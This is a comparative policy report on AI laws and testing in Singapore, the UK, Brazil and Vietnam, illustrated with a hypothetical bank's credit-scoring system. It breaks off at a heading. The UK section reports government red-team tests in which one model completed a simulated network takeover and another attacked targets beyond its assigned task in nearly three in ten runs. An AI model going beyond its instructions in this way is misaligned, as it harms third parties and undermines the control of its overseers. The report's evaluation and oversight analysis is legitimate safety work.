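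The controls should match the risk. A bank that uses AI only to proofread emails needs little more than a basic policy, while one that uses it for credit decisions needs stricter controls and particular attention to unfair refusals, The Straits Times reports in *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The bank's risk rating also depends on how much autonomy the AI has, so having an employee review each score for two minutes would lower the rating somewhat at most. Under the test that Korean officials described in January, the same review could remove the system from the high-impact category.

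The bank also remains accountable for AI that another company built. If it can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The developer of the example model has no duties under the guidelines, but a bank that needs test results for its own files will probably ask for them in the contract, and a developer that wants banks as customers has a reason to agree.

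The guidelines aren't legally binding on the bank. MAS sets binding requirements in notices, and breaking a guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. However, MAS can consider how well a bank follows guidelines when it assesses the bank's risk, and it can inspect the bank and supervise it more closely. Because MAS also licenses banks, few would tell it that they had decided not to keep an inventory. In practice, the example bank has to do the work by the two deadlines.

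There will probably be less pressure on the quality of that work. A supervisor can see at once whether an inventory exists, but needs much more skill to tell whether a fairness test used the right measure. MAS has some help from a toolkit for managing AI risk, developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms and published in March 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

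### Can voluntary tests prepare the way for a law?

Supporters of Singapore's approach argue that a government should find out which tests work before it requires any. Their best example is finance. MAS published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018 and began a project the next year to turn them into assessment methods and case studies. The 2026 guidelines build on that work. The process took eight years and the guidelines still aren't binding law, but Singaporean banks now have methods to follow.

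The joint exercises also support the argument. A 2024 law requiring companies to test agents with a judge model would have mandated a method whose results can differ from people's judgments on up to 41% of tasks. It is much better to discover this in an exercise than in a dispute over a fine.

The objection to voluntary testing is that deployers choose what they test. Fairness wasn't among the three risks that interested most deployers in the assurance pilot, although some may have counted it under compliance. The AI Verify Foundation also notes that 16 of the 17 applications were already live, so nearly all the tests came too late to inform the decision to launch. Because the deployers volunteered, the pilot doesn't reliably show how safe AI applications in Singapore are, though it is good evidence about testing methods.

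A binding law may still let developers choose their own tests, as South Korea's Article 32 seems to do. A law would have to name the risks that a company must test for to take that choice away. Singapore's material could supply much of the detail for ordinary applications, but it would need additions for credit scoring, most obviously a fairness test that works on language models.

Companies can also stop testing, which gives a legal duty a clearer advantage. The pilot's ground rules don't require a deployer to fix a fault or test again after changing the application. If the example bank switched to a new version of the model, its old results could quickly become useless. From October 2028, MAS will expect the bank to manage such a change, but an employer that used the same model to rank job applicants could skip the new test without breaching any AI-specific rule.

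## Testing frontier models without a statute in the United Kingdom

Like Singapore, the United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. Singapore mostly helps companies test their applications, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. No British law requires developers to allow this testing. Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers before it won the 2024 election, but by early December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill.

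### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would seek to establish suitable legislation for these developers, and they listed no bill.

That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the bill then in preparation as a way to address the public-safety risks of frontier AI while supporting economic growth.

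The government published no draft, so it is unclear which of the developers' promises the law would have covered. Developers had agreed to give the institute access to models. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to assess risks, set limits on them, and not develop or release a model they couldn't keep within those limits. If the law had covered only access, a developer could have ignored what the testers found. Including the Seoul promises would have made it much stronger, although each company would still have set its own limits.

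Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. Press reports in early 2025 linked the first delay to a wish to align with the new Trump administration. That October, a witness told parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the new year, according to the transcript. The witness also said the government intended the bill for "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

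On 16 July 2026, members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister's answer mentioned a "regulation for growth" bill and the institute's work, but not a frontier bill. The government's AI update of 7 September didn't list one either. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. The deadline for a response has since passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Britain has not formally abandoned its frontier bill, whereas Canada and Australia have dropped their plans for binding duties.

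### How the institute gets a model and tests it

The institute dates from November 2023, when leading developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test new models before release. But in May 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that the institute couldn't get access to some models, according to Computer Weekly. Wired-Gov records that the MPs wanted the next government to publicly name developers that withheld models, which would have put pressure on them without a new law.

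Campaigners have tried the same kind of pressure. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that wants to pause frontier development, coordinated a letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing enough about its safety tests.

To test a model before release, the institute has to agree terms with the developer. The developer then gives the testers remote access to an unreleased version, sometimes with certain safeguards switched off. The institute tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it can act outside human control, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. It shares its findings with the developer and may later publish some of them.

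Tests of a model with and without its safeguards have different uses. Suppose the institute gives the example model 40 simulated break-ins, and it completes 12 (30%) without safeguards and 1 (2.5%) with them. The 2.5% figure is the better guide to what an ordinary customer could do, while the 30% figure matters if someone steals the model or finds a way around the safeguards. A tester who could use only the public version would never see the 30% figure.

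The institute can do this work partly because it is well funded. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026), puts its technical staff at more than 100. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The British budget is therefore about $80 million, four times what South Korea's science ministry proposes to spend on all AI safety and trust in 2027. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

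### Two results from 2026

In April 2026 the institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model must be very reliable to complete an attack this long. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at about 96% of individual steps would finish 30% of the time, and one that succeeded at 99% would finish 72% of the time. In real attacks a model can often retry a failed step, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the danger.

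Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The test is good evidence that the model could take over a weakly defended network, but it doesn't show what would happen against a company with an alert security team.

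The second result comes from the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it ran before the model's release in early September and reported on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in nearly three in ten runs the model attacked targets outside its assigned task through software those targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in about one run in sixteen.

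The tests ran in a simulation, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so the figures don't predict how often the public version would go beyond its instructions. The comparison between the two models is more informative. The newer model went beyond its instructions more than four times as often as the older one, which is worrying. A company that tested only whether its model could carry out attacks on request might have missed this.

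Voluntary access produced useful evidence in both cases. But the findings on Astra came out more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing it, so early customers couldn't take them into account. And the decision to release the model was OpenAI's, whatever the institute told it beforehand.

### When a developer withholds a model

The weakness of voluntary access became clear the same month. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first.

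Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra. Even with that access, the institute could easily fail to test the most dangerous model if it doesn't receive all of the most capable ones.

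Washington later reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report covered by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) on 12 October. The same day, Narayan told parliament that Britain had worked with the laboratories and the US government to retain access, and that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This statement doesn't prove that access was back to normal, because the reports of the White House's request named OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Google, and Narayan didn't say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

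### A narrower clause in the cyber bill

The government has since proposed an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The amendment, proposed on 19 October, is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

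Commentators disagree about how much the new clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require developers to test their models. On this reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much weaker power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

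Smith opposes the clause, while Miller's company monitors AI agents and would gain from stricter rules. The regulations may settle which reading is right. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would cover suppliers to essential services, not every frontier developer. On Miller's, it would mostly apply after something had gone wrong, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The amendments don't appear to have succeeded, because a committee of MPs was still asking for such powers a month later.

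### The case for a statute

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes the most detailed case for a law. It praises the institute but identifies three things that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee: access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

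The last of these matters most. Suppose the institute estimates that the example model's safeguards block 95% of attempted break-ins, and the developer estimates 99%. In the Korean example, that was the difference between 39 successful break-ins a year and 8. Today the developer can rely on its own estimate and release the model, even if the institute's estimate is better. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its model meets it.

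The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The table is based on the committee's report and on Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

| Issue | Today | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer can refuse | A legal power to obtain access |
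| Claims that a model is safe | The developer judges its own model | The regulator can require independent verification |
| Incidents and near misses | The developer chooses whether to report them | Compulsory reporting |
| A model with serious risks | The developer decides whether to release it | The regulator can delay or ban its release |
| A dangerous training run | The developer decides whether to continue | The regulator can pause it |

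The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, also wants stronger rules. In a Lords debate in June, a speaker quoted its view that the government's approach was "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). After Narayan's October announcement, the Institute's policy lead, Nuala Polo, objected that developers still had no obligation. She told IT Pro that even compulsory incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of the incidents, and not to AI companies (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

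### The case against one

Supporters of the current system argue that developers cooperate because they trust the institute. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's access to important models. As in Japan, developers may be less open with testers who can punish them.

The committee's separate regulator would only partly solve this problem. The institute wouldn't issue the bans, but its evidence would inform them, so developers would still have a reason to be guarded. A legal power of access would stop developers from refusing outright, but it couldn't easily make them explain which tests were most likely to expose a problem.

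Voluntary testing can also change faster than a law, as in Singapore and Japan. The Tony Blair Institute calls Britain's reliance on existing regulators adaptable, but accepts that frontier AI may need a more centralised approach. However, speed is a weak argument against a law that only guarantees testers access to models, because they could still choose new tests for each one.

Others worry about investment and access to technology. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy-handed regulation that would stifle British competitiveness. Smith argues that Britain depends too much on American and Chinese models to risk delaying them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the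 EU, relative to the US.

These figures don't support her argument very well. Britain had no frontier AI law when developers delayed that 7%, so other rules or commercial reasons must explain those delays. The gap between Britain and the EU is four percentage points, and the EU's AI Act is only one of several possible causes. A British law might cause some delays, but the evidence suggests it would affect few models. However, Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by leaving it out.

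Relations with Washington are a more serious obstacle. Donald Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", and earlier in 2026 his administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If British law required access that the White House had forbidden, an American developer would probably obey the White House and keep its model out of Britain.

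A statute might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so a law requiring testing before a model's release in Britain wouldn't have applied. Washington changed its position after talks between governments, not after a legal challenge. A statute would be more useful for a model that a developer wants to sell in Britain, since the regulator could block the sale. It could also be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

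The government hasn't ruled out a law, and Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. It warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

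Burnham responded the next day by calling for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. He wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement included a promise to pass the cyber bill but didn't mention a frontier bill.

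### What the example developer and bank must do

The developer of the example model can release it in Britain today without assessing its dangerous capabilities, and can refuse if the institute asks for access. The developer has to obey general laws, such as those on data protection, but the model's 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP of training compute triggers no British duty. If the developer has signed the Seoul commitments, it has promised to assess the model, but breaking that promise could only embarrass it, not lead to a fine.

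The example bank has firmer duties because Britain regulates AI mainly at the point of use. Narayan told MPs this in May, according to Westminster Brief. British data protection law requires an organisation to assess the impact of automated profiling before using it for decisions that seriously affect people, which would normally include loan scoring. The assessment must cover risks to applicants' rights, so the bank should examine its wrongful refusals of people with employment gaps. If a high risk remains after the bank has taken precautions, it must consult the data protection regulator before starting the profiling.

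Failing to do this assessment can lead to a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. £8.7 million is about 500 times the maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which doesn't allow any fine for skipping an impact assessment. The UK therefore has the stricter duty for loan scoring, even though it has no AI statute.

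## Preparing the assessments in Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would introduce two assessments. The preliminary assessment classifies an AI system by risk, and the algorithmic impact assessment examines how a high-risk system affects people's rights. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, but in early December 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Lawmakers have changed the bill considerably, so summaries of different versions may list different duties.

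### Where the bill stands

A special Senate committee approved the bill without a roll call after a deal between the party groups, and the full Senate then passed it under an urgent procedure, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators who opposed it, although some later accounts call the vote unanimous. The Chamber received the bill in March 2025 and set up a special committee, which held 12 public hearings between May and September that year, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

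Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy who drafts the committee's opinion, meant to finish by the end of 2025. On 28 May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, promised the text for 9 June and said parliament could not delay any longer, although some people wanted to leave the matter until 2027 (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). On 9 June, Motta postponed the vote. The text was unfinished, and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

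On 5 November the Chamber's record still showed no opinion from Ribeiro and no date for a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The Senate's text is therefore still the latest. Ribeiro has said what he intends to change, but the Chamber does not yet have a text of its own.

The October 2026 elections don't seem to have sped up the AI bill. Afterwards, President Lula's government pressed for a different bill, on competition in digital markets, partly because it believed big technology companies had interfered in the elections, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026). The Chamber passed that bill on 3 December, as Veja's *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs* reports.

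The new Chamber, which takes office in February 2027, will probably handle the AI bill. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate carry over to the new term but special committees are dissolved, so the new deputies would need another committee and perhaps another rapporteur. If they amended the bill, it would return to the Senate, where two-thirds of the seats were up for election in October. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication. If the president signed and published it on 1 March 2027, companies would have until 28 February 2029 to prepare.

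### How the drafts differ

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023. AGORA's archive of AI laws has an English copy, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). Senator Eduardo Gomes, who steered the bill through the Senate, rewrote it several times. His *Complementação de Voto* presents the draft of 28 November 2024, which the Senate amended further before passing the final text twelve days later. The table compares the original bill, the November draft and what Ribeiro has announced.

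| Provision | Original bill, May 2023 | Draft of November 2024 | Ribeiro's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary | Not announced |
| Who decides which uses are high-risk | Lawmakers, with later additions by the authority | Lawmakers, with later additions by regulators | Regulators |
| Large-scale use as a reason to add a use to the list | Yes | No | Up to regulators |
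| Who can demand an explanation | Anyone an AI system affects | Anyone a high-risk system affects | Not announced |
| Deadline for the explanation | 15 days, extendable once | A "reasonable" time | Not announced |

### The preliminary assessment

Under Article 13 of the 2023 bill, providers had to assess every AI system before selling it or putting it into service. Providers of general-purpose systems had to include the intended uses in the assessment. If a provider concluded that its system wasn't high-risk, it had to keep a record of its reasoning. The authority could reclassify the system and penalise a provider whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful.

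In the November 2024 draft, this became Article 12, and "shall" became "may". The Senate's final text has the same wording. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, quotes it in a proposal to rewrite the article. Developers, distributors and deployers can all carry out the assessment.

Under the November draft, carrying out the assessment counts as good practice, can help a company show that it complies with the law, and may earn it priority when it applies for a conformity assessment. Regulators can also ask a company to carry out an assessment or hand over an existing one, so it is not always voluntary. The authority can still reclassify a system after giving notice and hearing the company's defence, and can order an algorithmic impact assessment if it gives reasons.

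The weakness is that a regulator has to know about a system before it can ask about it. The 2023 bill would have let an inspector demand the assessment record from any company and treat its absence as a breach, but under the later text a company with no record may have done nothing wrong. The duties for high-risk systems still apply if a company skips the assessment, and it may first learn of them from a regulator.

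A company doing the assessment would first check whether the bill bans the system as an excessive risk. The November draft bans systems intended to exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and systems that predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. It also bans any system that makes it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the developer intended. Direitos na Rede interprets the bill as allowing bans to be added to the list but not removed.

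If no ban applies, the company checks whether the system is high-risk. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide to the Senate text by the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, draws these criteria from Article 14:

- The system works in a sensitive field, such as health, transport, education or public safety.
- It is decisive for decisions that affect fundamental rights.
- It is very likely to harm people, and the harm would be serious.

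FIEMG's examples include hiring and dismissing workers, selecting students, and deciding who is eligible for public services. Any other system is low-risk, and few duties apply to it.

### Is credit scoring high-risk?

The 2023 bill's high-risk list expressly included assessing how much debt a person can take on and setting their credit rating. The Senate's list apparently no longer includes either. The change matters to the example bank, which could not have disputed a high-risk classification under the 2023 bill.

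The bank's preliminary assessment would start with the bans. The draft's ban on ranking people by their behaviour applies to public bodies, so it doesn't cover a private bank's loan scores. The bank could argue that its system doesn't meet the criteria for high-risk systems because finance isn't among the sensitive fields FIEMG mentions, but those fields are only examples, and a loan score can determine whether someone buys a home. The system also wrongly refuses 8% of creditworthy applicants with employment gaps, so the bank would find it hard to claim that harm is unlikely.

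The employee who spends two minutes on each application probably wouldn't help the bank's case. One amendment would have taken AI systems used in courts off the high-risk list if they had human supervision. Gomes rejected it because human supervision doesn't necessarily lower the risk, since people may trust the AI's results too much to question them. His reasoning applies just as well to a bank. Korean officials took nearly the opposite view in January 2026, when they said a human decision keeps a loan-screening tool out of the high-impact category.

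In the November draft, only people affected by high-risk systems can demand an explanation, contest a result or ask for human review. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of an automated decision, but FIEMG points out that this covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If credit scoring isn't classed as high-risk and an employee clicks "approve" or "refuse", a rejected applicant may have none of these rights.

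The definition of indirect discrimination also changed in the bank's favour. Marking people down for employment gaps looks neutral but probably disadvantages women who left work to raise children. Under the 2023 bill, such a rule was discriminatory unless the bank had a reasonable and legitimate justification for it. Under the November draft, it counts as indirect discrimination only if it is "abusive or unlawful", which an applicant would presumably have to show.

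The bank should still treat its system as high-risk. The authority can reclassify it, and regulators can add credit scoring to the list later. By then the bank might have made years of decisions without the records it would need to defend them.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

A company needs an algorithmic impact assessment if its system is high-risk or if the authority orders one. The November draft defines the assessment as an analysis of the system's effects on fundamental rights, with measures to prevent, reduce and reverse harm and to increase the benefits.

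Brazil's bill avoids the Korean problem of how to classify a bank that provides loans rather than AI. The November draft defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit, which clearly includes the example bank. The bank may also count as the scoring system's developer, since it built the system for a service it offers under its own name. The draft gives rights to anyone a system affects directly or indirectly, so the loan applicant doesn't have to be the bank's "user" to have them.

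Senator Laércio Oliveira objected that earlier versions of the bill required both developers and deployers to prepare an assessment, which he thought would create too much bureaucracy. Gomes partly accepted this objection and assigned duties according to each company's role. This approach is sensible if regulators apply it well, since developers and deployers hold different information.

The 2023 bill required assessments to cover, among other things, the foreseeable risks and benefits, the likelihood and severity of each harm, the number of people it could affect, how the system worked, the results of tests for discrimination, and the risk that remained after safeguards. It also required assessors to be functionally independent. By late 2024 senators were discussing a shorter list of minimum contents. An amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus would require assessments to cover the risks and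 benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. Regulations would set the method.

Because the assessment has to cover benefits too, the example bank would need to compare its system with what came before. Suppose its staff used to refuse 3% of all creditworthy applicants wrongly. With the invented figures used earlier, the yearly numbers are these:

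| Creditworthy applicants | Number | Wrongful refusals by staff | Wrongful refusals with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| With employment gaps | 5,000 | 150 | 400 |
| Without employment gaps | 45,000 | 1,350 | 600 |
| All | 50,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The system prevents 500 wrongful refusals a year overall but adds 250 for people with employment gaps. If a second employee reviewed this group's refusals, as in the Korean assessment, its wrongful refusals would fall to 160 a year, close to the old level. The bank could then fairly report that people with gaps are hardly worse off and everyone else is much better off, though the error rate for people with gaps would still be more than twice everyone else's.

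The 2023 bill treated the assessment as a continuous process, with regular updates at intervals the authority would set. Each update had to include some consultation with interested parties. The November draft gives sector regulators a larger role in the process and moves public participation to after the assessment. People with employment gaps could then comment on the bank's system, but probably only after it had started refusing them.

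The 2023 bill also required companies to publish their conclusions, leaving out trade secrets. Publication was still planned in late 2024, as shown by an amendment to let the health regulator decide whether assessments of medical systems go to everyone or only to health professionals. Regulators would also keep a public database of high-risk systems. These measures would give an applicant more information than Korea's impact assessment, which a company only has to attempt and can keep private, or Canada's questionnaire, which covers only federal public bodies.

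Companies may already have done some of the work. The data protection law provides for impact reports on risky uses of personal data, and the Senate text is meant to let companies prepare the algorithmic assessment together with such a report. As in Korea, the example bank could reuse its privacy documents but would have to add the analysis of wrongful refusals.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

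The bill has separate duties for general-purpose and generative systems that carry "systemic risk". The November draft defines this as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The definition doesn't mention training compute, so the example model's 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP wouldn't by itself determine whether the model carries systemic risk.

This definition can include models that a compute threshold misses. A distilled model trained with 2 x 10^24 FLOP is far below South Korea's threshold, but under Brazil's bill it could carry systemic risk if millions of people relied on it for medical advice. A model's risk could also become systemic without any further training if its number of users rose from a thousand to ten million.

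The drawback is that a developer can't calculate whether the definition covers its model. Almost any popular chatbot has *potential* effects on privacy or equality, and the definition doesn't specify how many people those effects must reach. It also focuses on effects on rights rather than on a model's capabilities. Help with a chemical weapon would plainly threaten people's lives, so it should count, but a developer that thinks of "rights" as privacy and discrimination might never test for it. Regulators would have to supply thresholds or examples, and compute could reasonably be one of several indicators.

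In the Senate text, the developer of such a system seems to have a firmer duty than the bank. It has to do a preliminary assessment for systemic risk. If it finds any, it has to document, before selling the system, its tests and the risks it couldn't remove, and publish a summary of its training data. The developer would still choose the tests and wouldn't need a regulator's approval.

The November draft does not cover research and testing before release, except for tests in real conditions. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and keep it in-house without any duty under the law. This leaves a gap, since theft or loss of control can happen before a model goes on sale. The example developer is also abroad, and according to The Rio Times, it is unsettled whether the bill applies to American developers.

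### Supervision and fines

The Senate text gives the main role to Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. The ANPD would coordinate the national regulatory system, the SIA, without authority over the other regulators. The example bank would probably deal mostly with the central bank, which already supervises its lending.

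The ANPD has recently become stronger. Veja reports that the government has invested in it and that it has fined TikTok millions for failing to protect minors. The fine is some evidence that the ANPD would use its powers, though judging whether a credit model is fair takes different skills from policing a social network.

The maximum fine is 50 million reais or 2% of turnover, according to Marcasur's *Approval of the Artifcial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, written by the law firm Dannemann Siemsen. For a large bank with a turnover of 10 billion reais, 2% would be 200 million, four times the fixed figure. The 2023 bill limited the total to 50 million per violation, which suggests that the fixed figure is a ceiling even when 2% of turnover is higher.

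A fine of 50 million reais is about $9 million at an assumed 5.5 reais to the dollar, or about 400 times the Korean maximum. It would pay for almost two days of the example model's training. Regulators could also suspend a system, which would probably worry a bank more than the fine.

### Who wanted the bill weaker

Gomes says his November draft regulates more after the fact and much less in advance. He distances it from the European approach, which he considers disproportionate and static.

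The official papers only partly explain who asked for the preliminary assessment to be voluntary. Gomes credits the change to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, who was mainly concerned with health care. But by his own summary, on this point she had asked only for an easier way to accept analyses by foreign authorities. In the same report, he rejected a proposal by de Jesus to delete the preliminary assessment, saying it was important for sorting systems by risk, which is hard to reconcile with letting companies skip it.

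Gomes's reason for dropping large-scale use as a criterion is weaker still. He accepted an amendment from Senator Izalci Lucas because most AI systems train on large amounts of data, so the criterion could burden nearly all of them. But the 2023 criterion concerned the number of people a system affects, the area it covers and how long it runs, so a laboratory that trains a huge model for ten researchers would not meet it.

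Pressure from business probably explains the changes to the bill better than the amendments themselves do. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, reported in December 2024 that the industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill. Another of its reports attributes an earlier failed vote to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to right-wing opposition. The site's politics may bias its account, but the direction of the changes fits it. The Senate also left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, according to the company blog Brownpipe, which calls the decision controversial.

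Businesses still aren't satisfied with the bill. A May column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argues that the Senate text promises predictability but could reduce it. FIEMG, which is more accepting, admits that limiting human review to high-risk systems leaves some people with weaker protection, but thinks the cost of reviewing every automated decision justifies the limit. That reasoning is fair for film recommendations, but much less so for loans if credit scoring is not on the high-risk list.

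The government supports regulation, and ministries helped negotiate the Senate text. Lula's party, PT (2024), called regulation essential while the Senate was debating the bill. The executive has since sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA. But after the elections the government focused on the digital markets bill, so the AI bill doesn't seem to be its top priority.

Ribeiro's plan could change the bill more than any of the Senate's amendments. In May 2026 he said he would remove the risk classification and let regulators decide what is high-risk, arguing that a technology can be risky when it is new and safe once people have tested it. On 11 November he again argued for flexible rules and also cited AI executives' fears of losing control of their systems, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026).

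He is right that a fixed list goes out of date, but the Senate text already lets regulators add to its list. Without any list, nothing would be high-risk until a regulator classified it, and no company would have to prepare an algorithmic impact assessment unless a regulator ordered one. The example bank's duties would then depend on whether and how soon the central bank acted on credit scoring.

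## Duties in the new AI laws of Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan

Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Taiwan adopted general AI laws between 17 November and 23 December 2025. None of these laws has a compute threshold or expressly requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. The Vietnamese and Kazakh laws impose duties directly on companies, while Taiwan's law mostly gives tasks to ministries.

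### How Vietnam classifies systems

Vietnam's law defines a provider as anyone who puts an AI system into use under their own name, regardless of who built it, and a deployer as anyone who uses a system in their business (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, government translation). The example bank is probably both, and it couldn't avoid the law by arguing, as a Korean lender might, that it provides loans, not AI.

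Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use.

| Risk level | Systems covered | Provider's duties before launch | State checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Those that could significantly harm life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Classification file, notice to the science ministry, conformity assessment | Regular inspections |
| Medium | Those that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | Classification file, notice to the ministry | Reports, random inspections or independent assessments |
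| Low | All others | None specific to this level | Mainly after incidents or complaints |

A provider that can't determine a system's risk level can ask the ministry for guidance, much as in Korea. A deployer relies on the provider's classification, but if the deployer changes the system in a way that creates new or higher risks, the deployer and provider must reclassify it together.

The medium level is about deception, not moderate harm. A system that treats people unfairly without misleading them is therefore either high-risk or low-risk.

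Vietnam's law defines high risk broadly, but the government has since narrowed the definition. Decree 142 took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk only if it is on a list issued by the prime minister, as Nam Dương explains in the newspaper legal advice column *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*

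Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems came out on 30 June and took effect on 15 August. It has 46 entries in six sectors (Vietnam Briefing, *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*), including 31 in transport (VGP, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). The others are in education, health care, banking, court proceedings, and ethnic and religious affairs. Employment isn't among the six sectors, so a private company's recruitment tool that automatically rejects thousands of applicants is at most medium-risk.

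### Is the example bank's system on the list?

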